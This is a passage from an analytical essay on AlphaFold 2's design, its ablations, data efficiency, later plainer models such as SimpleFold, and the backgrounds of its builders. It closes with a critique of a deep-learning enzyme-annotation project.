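where s runs over the sequences, and a and b are numbers that the network computes from what sequence s has at positions i and j. Take four sequences, and let the number be +1 for a positive charge and −1 for a negative one. If position i has +1, +1, −1, −1 and position j has −1, −1, +1, +1, every product is −1 and the sum is −4, which indicates a strong link. If position k has +1, −1, +1, −1, its products with position i are +1, −1, −1, +1, and they sum to 0. A statistician would recognize this as close to a covariance. The difference is that the network learns for itself which properties to multiply.

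The entries in the pair table can contradict one another. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart, but nothing in a plain table stops a network from putting them 20 Å apart. The triangle updates address this by revising each pair with the help of every third position:

change to pair (i, j) = Σ_k p(i, k) × q(j, k)

where p and q are again numbers that the network computes, this time from the pair table. For 300 positions, one such update involves 300³ = 27 million combinations, so it is expensive. A second kind of triangle update does a similar job through attention, an operation in which each entry takes a weighted average of others and the network computes the weights. Jumper and colleagues found that either kind alone could produce highly accurate structures, and that using both was better.

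The triangle rule applies to any three points, so knowing it takes no biology, but using it in a network was harder. AlQuraishi (2021), who builds protein prediction networks and reviewed the AlphaFold paper before publication, wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that many groups, including his own, had tried to enforce geometric constraints literally. He observed that AlphaFold 2 does not enforce the rule. Its designers arranged the network so that pairs that ought to agree can easily exchange information, and left the rest to training. He took this as a general lesson about how to put prior knowledge into deep learning.

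Jumper and colleagues call the block that combines these operations the Evoformer, and AlphaFold 2 stacks 48 of them. In each block, attention runs along the rows of the MSA, comparing positions within one protein, and down the columns, comparing proteins at one position. Researchers in computer vision had already used attention along one axis at a time, but here the reason for treating rows and columns differently is biological.

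To see what the blocks do, the team froze the finished network and trained a separate module to predict a structure from each block's output. For a protein called LmrP, the right structure appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging parts of the structure through nearly all of its blocks. Accuracy also depended on the MSA. It fell substantially when the MSA had fewer than about 30 related sequences, while sequences beyond about 100 added little. The team hypothesizes that the network needs evolutionary information to find the rough shape but can refine that shape largely without it.

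### From the table to a structure

The last stage, the structure module, places the atoms. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a rigid triangle of three atoms. This assumption comes from chemistry, since the bonds within the triangle barely stretch or bend. Each triangle has its own position and orientation, together called its frame, and all the frames start at the same point, facing the same way.

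The module ignores a more obvious chemical fact, that a bond joins each amino acid to the next. Jumper and colleagues call the result a "residue gas", because the amino acids float freely. The network often breaks the chain while it works, which lets it improve one region without moving the others to keep the chain connected. Requiring an intact chain throughout would have made the problem harder. The team penalized broken chains only late in training and repaired the remaining faults afterwards with Amber, a conventional set of equations for the forces between atoms. The repair did not raise GDT or lDDT.

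To move the frames, the module uses invariant point attention. For each amino acid the network places several points in space, at positions that it defines relative to that amino acid's own frame. Two amino acids then influence each other more if their points are close together. In simplified form,

weight of j for i ∝ exp(match in content + pair entry − γ × Σ |point of i − point of j|²)

where γ is a positive number that the network learns. Turning the whole protein moves all the points together and leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the weights do not depend on which way the protein is facing. The module as a whole is equivariant, meaning that if its input rotates, its output rotates in the same way. This relies on a symmetry of physical space that is not specific to proteins, though the preference for nearby points suits molecules well.

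During training, a measure called the frame-aligned point error (FAPE) tells the network how wrong its structure is. It lays the prediction over the measured structure so that one amino acid's frame matches exactly, then records how far each atom is from its true place. Large errors count only up to a cap. The calculation is repeated for every frame k and atom i:

FAPE = average over k and i of min(cap, |predicted position of i relative to k − true position of i relative to k|)

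Living things build proteins almost entirely from one of the two mirror forms of each amino acid, and FAPE takes this into account. A penalty on distances alone would not rule out a protein's mirror image, because all the distances between its atoms are correct. FAPE distinguishes the two, and Jumper and colleagues call it the main source of handedness in AlphaFold.

Two further parts, recycling and self-distillation, encode no facts about proteins. Recycling feeds the network's output back in as input three times so that each pass can improve on the last. Jumper and colleagues relate this to earlier work in computer vision. Self-distillation came from image recognition. The team trained a first network, used it to predict the structures of 355,993 sequences, and kept the confident predictions. It then trained a second network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions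 and 25% from the PDB. The team therefore didn't need anyone else's model to produce the distilled data. Self-distillation helps with proteins because far more sequences than structures are known, but other fields also have plenty of unlabelled data.

AlphaFold 2's parts encode less biology than its reputation might suggest. The MSA relies on evolution, while the frames and the handedness rely on basic chemistry. The pair table, the triangle updates and the invariant attention rely on geometry that holds for any object. All these facts were in textbooks before 2018, but nobody had a network that could make good use of them.

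### Removing one part, then two

Jumper and colleagues ran ablations on 87 protein domains from the 2020 round of CASP and 2,261 newer chains from the PDB. The most surprising result was how little accuracy fell without invariant point attention, the equivariant part of the network. Jumper recalled being confused that many researchers had seized on equivariance as "the answer", because removing it lost only two or three of the roughly 30 GDT points. AlQuraishi called the result shocking. Without this part, the network outputs coordinates in an arbitrary orientation, which he would have thought too crude to work.

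When the team removed both invariant point attention and recycling, accuracy dropped considerably. AlQuraishi thinks this is because both refine a rough structure, so either can largely make up for the loss of the other. His claim that removing recycling alone left accuracy nearly unchanged is probably too strong. A reader of his post pointed to a large drop in lDDT, and Jumper and colleagues say that recycling contributes "markedly" to accuracy.

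The same thing happened with the sequence databases. When the team predicted the CASP proteins again without BFD, a custom-made public collection of about 2.2 billion protein sequences, accuracy fell by 0.4 GDT on average. Without MGnify, another large collection, it fell by 0.7. Without both it fell by 6.1, more than five times the sum of the separate losses. Most proteins hardly changed, but a few lost over 20 points, which fits the finding that accuracy falls sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences.

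If two parts can stand in for each other, removing either one alone makes both look unimportant. The single ablations therefore cannot be added up to divide the accuracy between biology and engineering, but they can still rule some things out. Explicit physics contributed nothing measurable, since the Amber repair did not change the scores. The network also places hydrogen bonds well, although nobody gave it a formula for them.

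Evolutionary information mattered a great deal, and AlphaFold 2 was less accurate on proteins with few known relatives. This information explains why structures can be predicted from sequences, but it does not explain AlphaFold 2's lead over the several other CASP teams that also used the BFD sequence database.

In his Nobel slides, Jumper asks which parts mattered and answers "All of it". He then lists ideas he had no time to describe, including data engineering, recycling, gated updates and how the team set the network's initial weights. Several of these are machine-learning craft. AlQuraishi had expected to find that DeepMind had solved some of its problems with brute computing power, but he concluded that good software and engineering had made that unnecessary. He guessed that academic groups would have needed at least five or six years to match the result.

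### Was research worth a hundred times the data?

In his talk, Jumper said that machine-learning projects combine data, computing power and research, and that people talk too little about research. Everyone had the same data. The final training run used 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for less than two weeks, which he considered within a university's reach, although he added that the real cost lies in all the ideas that fail. He said the research had been worth "a hundredfold" of the data.

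His evidence came from AlQuraishi's laboratory. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt AlphaFold 2, including the training code, which DeepMind had not released. They tested their version on nearly 200 proteins from CAMEO, a service that continuously tests prediction programs on new structures. OpenFold's mean lDDT was 91.1 and AlphaFold 2's was 91.3.

The team then retrained OpenFold on small random samples of the known structures. With 1,000 protein chains, or 0.76% of the full training set, it reached an lDDT of 64. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median of 62 at CASP in 2018. With 10,000 chains, OpenFold passed 81 within 7,000 training steps. With the full set, it peaked at 83 after 20,000 steps.

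These results show that the AlphaFold 2 design needs far fewer structures than its predecessor to reach a similar level. The figure of one hundred is much less certain, because the score of 64 comes from CAMEO proteins and the 62 from CASP proteins, which can be much harder. In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran several programs on a later CAMEO set and on proteins from the 2020 CASP. AlphaFold 2 scored about 4 lDDT points lower on the CASP proteins, and the academic program RoseTTAFold about 9 lower. ESMFold, which replaces the MSA with a language model trained on protein sequences, scored nearly 15 lower. Ahdritz and colleagues compared different sets, so these gaps can't be used to correct their scores exactly, but a two-point lead could easily vanish or reverse on a common test. The small runs were also short and went without self-distillation, which biases the comparison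 against them.

Each of the 1,000 proteins in the experiment still came with its MSA, drawn from the full sequence databases, so the hundredfold reduction applies to measured structures, not to biological data in general.

The exchange rate between design and data also holds only at low accuracy. An lDDT of 62 to 64 is roughly where the first AlphaFold stood, too low for experimentalists to trust. Nobody knows how many structures the old design would have needed to match AlphaFold 2, and perhaps no number would have been enough. Data mattered too, since going from 1,000 to 10,000 chains added 17 points. The near tie between 81 and 83 does not show that 10,000 chains would have been enough for the finished system, because it compares networks early in training. A full run of about 50,000 GPU hours took OpenFold to 91, and Ahdritz and colleagues warn that the briefly trained networks had not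 learned the rarer structural elements.

The variety of the training proteins mattered more than their number. A network trained on only 10% of the known fold types, about 6,400 chains, did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random. Yet networks trained almost entirely on helices or almost entirely on sheets, the two most common building blocks of proteins, still scored above 70 on proteins that contain both. Their training sets did include a few examples of the missing kind, but a network that had merely memorized shapes should have done much worse.

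Even if the hundredfold figure were exact, it would measure the effect of design research rather than of biological knowledge. OpenFold replaces the whole 2018 design with the whole 2020 design, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of using evolution, the triangle updates, recycling and better initial weights. The result fits the bound that Goldblum and colleagues used, in which a good assumption can replace many examples. But most of AlphaFold 2's assumptions are about geometry, and a machine-learning researcher who had studied the problem closely could have known them. On this evidence, the 30-point gain came mainly from design research, which used some knowledge of proteins and would have achieved little without the archive.

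### Plainer networks since 2024

In the interview *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (Machine Learning Street Talk, 2026), Jumper said that he did not love the bitter lesson as people apply it, and called AlphaFold 2 "the opposite of that". This seems right for 2020, when a purpose-built design beat all its competitors using the same archive they had and a modest amount of computing. But Sutton's thesis is about what happens later, when computation is cheaper and general methods catch up, and researchers have since removed some of the purpose-built parts.

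AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to drugs and other molecules. According to Blopig's *Is attention all you need for protein folding?*, a post on a blog by protein researchers, DeepMind replaced invariant point attention with standard attention in this version. Ablations of AlphaFold 2 had already suggested that invariant point attention was nearly dispensable. AlphaFold 3 kept the pair table and the triangle updates, but it produces structures by diffusion, starting from random noise and turning it into a structure step by step.

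Blopig explains a drawback of giving up built-in geometry. Standard attention compares positions using waves, and in three dimensions the comparison is roughly cos(Δx) + cos(Δy) + cos(Δz), where the Δs are the differences between two points along each axis. For two points half a unit apart, the sum is 2.88 whether the gap runs along one axis or diagonally across all three. For points 3 units apart, it is 1.01 along an axis and −0.48 along the diagonal. The comparison therefore reflects distance reliably only at close range, and the network must learn the rest from examples.

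SimpleFold, which Wang and colleagues built at Apple and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, goes much further than AlphaFold 3. It has no MSA, pair table, triangle updates or invariant attention, only standard transformer blocks of the kind used to generate images from text. To train it, the team mixed each known structure x with random noise ε,

x_t = t × x + (1 − t) × ε

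and had the network predict x − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the structure. At t = 0 there is only noise and at t = 1 only the protein. The team also rotated the training structures at random, so that the network could learn from examples the symmetry that AlphaFold 2 had built in.

The largest version of SimpleFold has about 3 billion parameters, compared with 95 million in AlphaFold 2. The table gives the mean GDT that Wang and colleagues measured on 70 proteins from the 2020 CASP and 183 from CAMEO. The last three rows show a smaller SimpleFold with 700 million parameters, which the team trained on different data.

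| Model | CASP proteins | CAMEO proteins |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 78.3 | 84.4 |
| ESMFold | 62.2 | 82.6 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 63.9 | 80.2 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 51.3 | 74.6 |
| SimpleFold, 700 million: PDB and other models' predictions | 59.1 | 78.8 |
| SimpleFold, 700 million: PDB and its own predictions | 56.5 | 74.9 |
| SimpleFold, 700 million: PDB only | 50.1 | 72.6 |

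The plain design comes within about four points of AlphaFold 2 on the easier CAMEO proteins but is more than 14 behind on the harder CASP proteins. Larger models were more accurate, but the gains were shrinking. Going from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters, with more than four times as many training structures, added only 0.9 points on the CASP set. To overtake AlphaFold 2 on these proteins, general methods will need something besides another doubling in size.

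SimpleFold was more accurate than AlphaFold 2 on 62 proteins designed from scratch, with a GDT of 87.7 against 85.0. Such proteins have no evolutionary relatives, so AlphaFold 2 lacks its main source of information. SimpleFold also had the advantage of training on two more years of PDB structures. Still, building knowledge into a model can limit it to cases where that knowledge applies.

It is less clear whether SimpleFold does without domain knowledge or inherits it. The largest version was trained on about 8.7 million structures, of which only around 160,000 came from experiments. AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold predicted the rest. Both contain the triangle updates that SimpleFold leaves out, so SimpleFold may have benefited from those updates indirectly by learning from their predictions.

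Wang and colleagues tested this objection directly. They trained the 700-million-parameter version on PDB structures alone, had it predict structures for a large set of sequences, trained a new network on those predictions, and then repeated the process once. On the CASP proteins, this closed 6.4 points of the 9-point gap between the PDB-only version and the one trained on other models' predictions. On the CAMEO proteins, it closed 2.3 points of a 6.2-point gap. The other models' predictions therefore helped, but the team was right that the plain design can work reasonably well without them.

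In this test, though, SimpleFold still inherited knowledge from earlier models and from the field, through its training data, inputs and training score rather than its architecture. The sequences came from a collection that the team had already filtered by how confident the earlier models were, so those models influenced the choice of training data. SimpleFold also receives each protein through ESM-2, a protein language model that other researchers had trained on protein sequences and that stays fixed throughout. ESM-2 has no structural biology built in, but it learns from the products of evolution, which is also where an MSA gets its information. The network starts from standard local shapes for each amino acid, which a rule-based chemistry program supplies, and part of its training score imitates lDDT, the field's own measure of accuracy.

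In the failures that Wang and colleagues show, SimpleFold mostly gets the helices and sheets right but arranges them wrongly relative to one another. ESMFold makes similar errors on some of the same proteins, and the team suspects that both models inherit them from the language model they share. Blopig had guessed that plain transformers could learn the coarse arrangement of a protein but would need custom parts for the fine detail. These failures suggest that the coarse arrangement is also a problem, at least for a network without an MSA.

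## Who built AlphaFold and what they knew

AlphaFold 2 drew on a modest number of facts about proteins and a great deal of design research. Jeremy Howard argues that breakthroughs of this kind come from scientists who learn machine learning. John Jumper, who led the project, fits that description well. When he joined DeepMind in 2017, he had worked on computer models of proteins for about nine years and had used machine learning in his doctorate. But he also had dozens of colleagues, Google's computers and no need to apply for grants, so his career alone does not prove Howard right.

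### Jumper's route to proteins

Jumper studied physics and mathematics at Vanderbilt University. In 2007 he went to Cambridge on a Marshall Scholarship to do a doctorate in theoretical condensed matter physics. He said in the Association of Marshall Scholars' *The Prediction Problem* that the only application of his group's work was high-pressure hydrogen at the centre of Jupiter. He left after a year and applied for jobs in finance. A New York firm known for hiring physicists as traders gave him a job in basic research instead.

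At D. E. Shaw Research, Jumper worked on molecular dynamics, according to the Royal Society's *Dr John Jumper FRS*. Molecular dynamics programs calculate the forces on a protein's atoms and move the atoms forward in tiny time steps. He stayed for three years, according to 听雨 (2026), in *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将*, and in 2011 began a doctorate in chemistry at the University of Chicago.

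"When I started, I knew no chemistry. None," Jumper said in UChicago News' *How an 'accidental chemist' honed his approach at UChicago*. He kept a week ahead of the undergraduates he was teaching. His supervisors were Karl Freed, a theorist, and Tobin Sosnick, who ran experiments. Jumper also spent about three months making proteins in another laboratory. He was bad at it, but he learned what experimentalists find easy or hard and where their uncertainties come from. For his thesis he wrote a program that simulated folding and learned its parameters from the PDB. The program still took about a week to simulate a single protein.

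Jumper finished his PhD in 2017, spent a few months as a postdoctoral researcher and moved to DeepMind late that year. *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes him as saying that Demis Hassabis "took a real chance" by letting him lead the team six months after his PhD. The Association of Marshall Scholars puts his appointment later, after the 2018 round of CASP. By either account, he was leading the team when it discarded the first AlphaFold and started again. In June 2026 he announced his move to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and neither side disclosed his new role at the time. 听雨, citing Bloomberg, reported that he had by then become a core member of Google's team for AI coding tools.

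Jumper's career supports Howard's view up to a point. He knew the problem and its users before he joined an AI company. But he was a physicist who had learned about proteins, chemistry and machine learning more or less together, rather than an established biologist who retrained. He also specialized in simulation, which AlphaFold 2 hardly uses.

The best evidence that Jumper's double training mattered concerns the frames, the rigid triangles of atoms that AlphaFold 2 moves through space. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that he came up with the idea of attention between points attached to these frames around the time he started at DeepMind. He had been thinking about how rigid the backbone of each amino acid is. The frames then allowed the team to define the error measure FAPE, which he considers one of the early breakthroughs. His idea for the network seems to have come directly from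 knowing the molecule, though the backbone's rigidity is textbook knowledge that a colleague might have supplied.

The team learned other lessons only by trying things. At one stage, the part of the network that handled pairs of amino acids combined attention with convolutions. Somebody removed the convolutions without replacing them, and the smaller network was more accurate. Jumper describes what the team had learned about how networks behave on proteins as a "science local to your area". Neither a structural biologist nor a machine-learning researcher would have had this knowledge at the start.

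### The rest of the team

Jumper's Nobel slides list 19 authors for the first AlphaFold and 34 for AlphaFold 2, with 11 people on both lists. Most of the best-known names came from machine learning or computing. Andrew Senior, first author of the first AlphaFold paper, had worked on speech recognition at Google. David Silver had led AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Olaf Ronneberger had co-invented U-Net, a network that outlines cells and organs in medical images, so he had at least worked with biological data. Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. One AlphaFold 2 author, Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University, came from outside DeepMind. He is a bioinformatician who writes software for searching huge collections of protein sequences.

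Mohammed AlQuraishi competed against DeepMind in 2018. That year, in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, he wrote that DeepMind's group had about ten researchers, most of them experts in machine learning. Two years later, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he wrote that the problem had needed some domain expertise, which the team's composition reflected "a bit", but that the hard parts were by then machine-learning problems.

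David Jones of University College London, a co-author of the first AlphaFold, was the specialist with the clearest role. He holds posts in both computer science and structural biology, and had used machine learning on proteins since his doctorate. DeepMind hired him as a consultant before it knew whether it could do anything useful with proteins, and much of his work was helping to find out. In *Episode 1, Predicting protein structure*, he told the journalist Marx that DeepMind's ideas about protein structure had been somewhat out of date, but its machine learning had been far ahead of anything he knew in bioinformatics.

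The team did not know about the work on evolutionary correlations that several groups, including Jones's, had begun around 2011. Jones thought a solution would come from this work, and that academics lacked the computing power to take it further. The work was public, so the team could have found it by reading, but Jones could also tell them which of the field's many ideas were worth pursuing.

DeepMind also asked specialists about the purpose of the work. Janet Thornton, a former director of the European Bioinformatics Institute who had supervised Jones's doctorate, remembered that the team came to see her and wanted to know only what she would use the structures for if they could predict them.

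Jones is not listed as an author on the AlphaFold 2 paper, and the system's results surprised him. He had expected DeepMind to win again in 2020, but not to make so large a jump without any new source of information. For a while, he and others assumed that the company was hiding a trick. When the details came out, he concluded that AlphaFold 2 did what everyone else had been doing, but in a better and more uniform way.

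### Why the specialists lost

The academic groups DeepMind beat are the first evidence against Howard's explanation. They had the same public structures and sequence databases as DeepMind, and a blind test every two years. According to AlQuraishi, dozens of groups and perhaps a few hundred researchers were working on the problem in 2018, with decades of experience. He called their defeat by a team of ten "a serious indictment of academic science".

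AlQuraishi thought that Jinbo Xu's and Yang Zhang's groups together knew enough to build something that might have rivalled the first AlphaFold. Xu's group had brought deep convolutional networks to protein structure prediction in 2016. By 2018 it was predicting the distances between amino acids, but it fed them into a rather simple folding program. Zhang's group had a sophisticated folding program but gave it only yes-or-no predictions of which amino acids touch. The two groups worked separately, and largely in secret, because groups in the field guarded their methods until each CASP was over, whereas machine-learning researchers share results every few months. CASP had made protein structure a well-posed problem, but the secrecy around it also slowed research.

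Specialists were also wrong about some things. Most assumed that predicted contacts had to go through a complicated folding procedure, and AlQuraishi met resistance when he proposed a network that produced a structure directly. DeepMind shared the assumption at first. It tried assembling proteins from fragments, as other groups did, and found only halfway through the 2018 contest that gradient descent on its predicted score was enough. The team made this mistake despite being outsiders, and corrected it by testing alternatives quickly.

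AlQuraishi credited DeepMind for its science as well as its engineering. The first AlphaFold corrected its score against a "reference state", which removes biases that would otherwise distort the predicted distances. The idea came from older protein research, and he took its use as a sign that the team understood that research well. He guessed that about half of the improvement over other programs came from a few simple ideas like this one, and half from careful engineering of the network.

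AlQuraishi's own entry is evidence against the single-person version of Howard's view. He knew both proteins and machine learning, and he had built the first network trained as a single unit to go from a sequence to a structure, as AlphaFold 2 later was. He had the right idea early but lacked the team to make it work, and his network did badly at CASP in 2018. He had chosen not to use full alignments of related sequences, which he later thought may have been a strategic mistake. CASP's automatic checks rejected his predictions because some of the torsion angles, which describe how the chain twists around its bonds, were physically impossible. He had to pass the predictions through another program, which changed them. He also had no time to retrain the network on recent data. On one target the overall shape looked right, but the GDT was only 34.

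AlQuraishi criticised drug companies most harshly in the essay. They employ large numbers of specialists, and some have private collections of structures that match or exceed the PDB for particular protein families. They were also far richer than any university laboratory and had more to gain from predicting protein structures than Google's parent company did. AlQuraishi blamed their research departments for concentrating on individual drug programmes and spending almost nothing on prediction methods. Because the companies never made a serious attempt, this is weak evidence about domain knowledge. It does show that an organisation can have knowledge, data and money for years without combining them.

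### Engineers, computers and time

The DeepMind team did not have to wait two years to learn how well its system worked. Hassabis encouraged what Jumper called "leaderboard-driven development". The team collected about 100 proteins that were new to the network, scored every change to the system on them, and ranked it against all previous versions. Jumper could not have worked this way with his simulations, because at a week per protein, scoring one change on 100 proteins would take 100 weeks of computing. At ten minutes per protein it takes about 17 hours. The specialists understood blind testing well, but DeepMind had made it part of the daily routine, a habit from machine learning.

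Testing many ideas also takes many computers. The final training run was modest, but most of the ideas a team tries never reach the final version. Jumper said that a machine-learning researcher who is wrong nine times out of ten is doing very well. He also compared AlphaFold 2 to 18 doubles in baseball instead of one or two home runs. Taken literally, 18 successes at one in ten would mean about 180 attempts. If each attempt took as much computing as the final run, about two weeks on 128 cores, one set of 128 cores would need nearly seven years to run them all. Ten sets would need a little over eight months. Real teams stop bad runs early and test on smaller networks, so the search probably took less computing than this. Still, a university with enough computers for the final run might not have had enough for the search.

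Jones began the project thinking that anyone with a lot of computing power could do better than the academics. He later decided that he had underestimated the machine learning. In the interview he guessed that universities would have reached a similar solution after about ten years, when computers were faster, although he allowed that it might never have happened. He said an academic project usually has one postdoctoral researcher and whatever a single grant can buy. DeepMind could work on every part of the problem at once.

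DeepMind could also hire research engineers, who turn scientific ideas into large, reliable software. According to AlQuraishi, academic laboratories had almost none because they could not pay competitive salaries. Jones noticed that DeepMind treated these engineers as equals of the scientists. He writes his own programs, and he found the difficulty of putting AlphaFold 2's parts together almost unimaginable.

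After the 2020 contest, in which AlphaFold 2 gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, AlQuraishi ranked the reasons for its success. He put the people first, then the organisation, with money and computers below that. He thought that a different group, even inside DeepMind, would probably have had a different outcome. DeepMind's researchers had little administration to do and stayed in the same job for years, whereas students and postdocs keep leaving universities, as they should. The summary that the team submitted to CASP named 18 joint first authors. Academic careers depend on individual credit, so few academics could share it that way without hurting their prospects.

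For several months after the restart, Jumper's new system was worse than the old one. He felt pressure from the company's leadership to do well, but they let him continue. A doctoral student or a group near the end of a grant would have found it harder to abandon the best program in the world for one that did not yet work as well.

AlQuraishi thought this way of working was good for answering questions but not for asking them. He thought the interesting part of most biology was deciding what to ask, but that protein structure was a major exception.

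### RoseTTAFold

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington was the strongest group of specialists in the contest. It had developed Rosetta, for many years a leading program for modelling proteins, and it came second in 2020. The laboratory had already learned from DeepMind after the 2018 contest, when it worked with collaborators to build trRosetta. This program used a deep network to predict the distances between amino acids and their relative orientations, then used Rosetta to fold the protein.

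DeepMind only outlined AlphaFold 2 at the 2020 meeting, and AlQuraishi complained that the talk had hardly any technical detail. Still, specialists could learn from it that the network took the related sequences directly as input, was trained as a single unit and revised its own output.

Baker's group, with the computational chemist Minkyung Baek as lead author, used ideas of this kind in RoseTTAFold. Its network handles the sequences, the distances between pairs of amino acids and the three-dimensional coordinates in three tracks that keep exchanging information. The group published it in July 2021, the same day DeepMind published the AlphaFold 2 paper. RoseTTAFold was almost as accurate as AlphaFold 2. AlQuraishi, who had reviewed DeepMind's papers, wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that DeepMind had planned its code release well before Baker's group posted its preprint. Some people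 had assumed that RoseTTAFold forced the release.

The specialists took about seven months to come near a result that Jones thought universities would need a decade to reach. They can't have been as far behind in machine learning as the 2020 scores suggested, and their resources were evidently enough for a good imitation. They had lacked the knowledge of which direction would work. According to AlQuraishi, nobody knew before AlphaFold 2 whether there was a path from the available data to accurate structures. Afterwards, he said, the remaining problems were engineering, which can still be very hard, but competent experts know what the pieces are.

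RoseTTAFold is good evidence that domain specialists can take up new machine learning quickly, but not that they make the breakthroughs, because Baker's laboratory was following DeepMind's. It also suggests that computing power is less decisive, at least for the second group to succeed, since the laboratory did not have to test most of the ideas that DeepMind had tried and dropped.

### What one case can settle

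AlQuraishi called DeepMind "a complete outsider to the field", with almost no experience in the molecular sciences. This was fair about the company but not about everyone on the project. Jumper had nine years of experience in protein modelling, and Jones had spent most of his career on structure prediction. AlphaFold is therefore not an example of success without domain knowledge. The project also needed that knowledge, since AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell sharply when the team removed most of the evolutionary data whose value Jones had stressed to DeepMind. It doesn't follow that the knowledge had to come from a specialist on the team, because nearly all of it was in print.

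The case is much weaker evidence about where the credit should go, because a leader with both kinds of training, a mixed team and a rich, patient employer all came together in one project. Comparing the 2018 and 2020 versions separates these factors slightly. DeepMind was behind both, and Jumper says that both learned from exactly the same training data. Yet the first AlphaFold gave the best prediction for only about a third of the targets, so the institution and its money were not enough by themselves. Between the two contests, Jumper took charge, 23 new authors joined, Jones dropped out of the author list, and attention networks, which Google researchers had introduced for language in 2017, became widely known. Any of these changes could account for part of the improvement.

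DeepMind's rivals Xu, Jones and AlQuraishi each combined knowledge of proteins with machine learning, but none of them reached AlphaFold's accuracy first, so having both in one person is not enough. It might still be necessary. Testing that would require a team with DeepMind's engineers, computers and time but nobody who had worked on proteins, and no such team entered the contest.

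## Projects that failed for want of domain knowledge

AlphaFold's builders had domain knowledge, so their project cannot show what happens without it. People who stress domain knowledge often point instead to projects that went wrong. Specialists have closely examined three groups of such projects: a program that assigned functions to bacterial enzymes, two efforts to discover new materials, and hundreds of programs for detecting Covid-19 in chest scans. In each group, they found errors that they thought their field's knowledge would have prevented. But a failure supports the strong claim only if the builders lacked that knowledge and having it would probably have prevented the error.

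### Enzymes in *E. coli*

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Biochemists classify them with four-number Enzyme Commission codes, which run from the broad type of reaction to the exact one. Codes that begin 2.7.1, for example, include enzymes that attach phosphate to various sugars, and the fourth number identifies the sugar. Even in *E. coli*, one of the best-studied bacteria, about a quarter of the proteins have no precisely known function.

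*Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that predicts the codes used to classify enzymes by the reactions they catalyse. The team collected 22 million enzyme sequences from UniProt, a public protein database, and held back a random tenth for testing. On the test set the network did much better than a standard search tool that copies the code of the most similar known enzyme. The team then ran it on 1,569 poorly understood *E. coli* proteins, and it produced codes for 464 of them. Laboratory tests on three of these proteins detected the predicted reaction each time. KAIST, the Korean institute where most of the team worked, announced that the program had been used to "discover 464 enzymes".

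In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) checked 453 of the predictions one by one against databases and the literature.

| Result of the check | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than existing knowledge | 27 |
| Correct, and supported by publications that UniProt had missed | 3 |
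| Impossible to confirm or refute | 42 |
| Wrong, with the same code repeated across many proteins | 126 |
| Wrong for other reasons | 119 |

Thomas's figures of 135 known functions and 148 repeated ones came from an earlier version of this critique. Of the 136 known functions, 121 had the same code in UniProt, and about 105 of those codes were already in the release that Kim's team trained on. Nearly a quarter of the predictions therefore repeated answers from the source of the training data.

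Many of the other errors contradicted published experiments. The program labelled the protein YrhB as the maker of a compound that another *E. coli* protein, QueD, is known to make. Bacteria without a working QueD cannot make the compound, so YrhB does not make it. The program also labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of sensor enzyme. None of the 12 resembles that family, and experiments had already shown that eight have other functions.

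The critics also measured which amino acids had influenced each prediction. When the program was right, a few amino acids had a strong influence, often at places known to matter for the reaction, but when it was wrong, hardly any did. In those cases it seems to have had little evidence to use and to have predicted codes that were common in its training data.

Its high test score did not reveal this, partly because the test enzymes were a random sample of proteins that already had codes, while poorly understood proteins often don't resemble any well-studied protein. Estimates of the share of proteins in UniProt with any link to experimental data range from under 0.5% to 15%, and programs inferred the codes of most others from similar sequences, so the test mostly measured agreement with earlier software. The network could also choose only among the 2,802 codes in its training set, so it could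 not give a correct answer for a protein with a truly new function.

### Why three laboratory tests missed the errors

Kim's team picked the three test proteins at random from candidates that were likely to dissolve in water, one from each of three broad classes. Since 54% of the predictions were wrong, the chance that none of three random picks would be wrong is about 0.46³, or 10%. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues judged one of the three predictions correct, one uncertain and one wrong, which is about what a random draw should give.

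All three tests were positive because they measured whether a purified protein can carry out a reaction in a test tube, and many enzymes can weakly carry out reactions that are not their function in the cell. The program's wrong prediction was that YciO has the same function as TsaC, an enzyme that helps modify the molecules that bring amino acids to the cell's protein-building machinery. The two proteins probably descend from the same ancestral protein, and YciO did carry out the reaction in the test tube. But it made 0.14 nanomoles of product per litre per minute, about 20,000 times less than the 2.8 micromoles TsaC made in a similar experiment.

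Kim's team had compared YciO with the equivalent of TsaC from a different bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, and YciO performed better. A specialist would have chosen *E. coli*'s own TsaC as the baseline. A specialist might also have known about the genetic evidence. Thomas explains that more than a decade earlier, de Crécy-Lagard had found that *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC, even when the cell makes extra YciO. If YciO did the same job, the cell should survive. In many species the gene for YciO sits next to one involved in processing the RNA of ribosomes, which suggests that this is YciO's real role.

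The project lacked a narrow kind of domain knowledge. Kim's team worked in metabolic engineering and bioengineering laboratories and knew how to purify an enzyme and measure its activity. Someone with no knowledge of biology could have found most of the 136 known functions by searching UniProt and noticed the repeated codes by counting them. Deciding that the repeats were wrong took more knowledge, because *E. coli* really does have 29 histidine kinases. Catching the YciO error required knowing that protein's history or searching the literature thoroughly.

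Kim and colleagues were more careful than the announcement, calling their results predictions and saying that experiments were still needed. According to Thomas, de Crécy-Lagard contacted both the authors and the journal, and her critique was rejected several times before another journal published it.

### GNoME and crystallographic disorder

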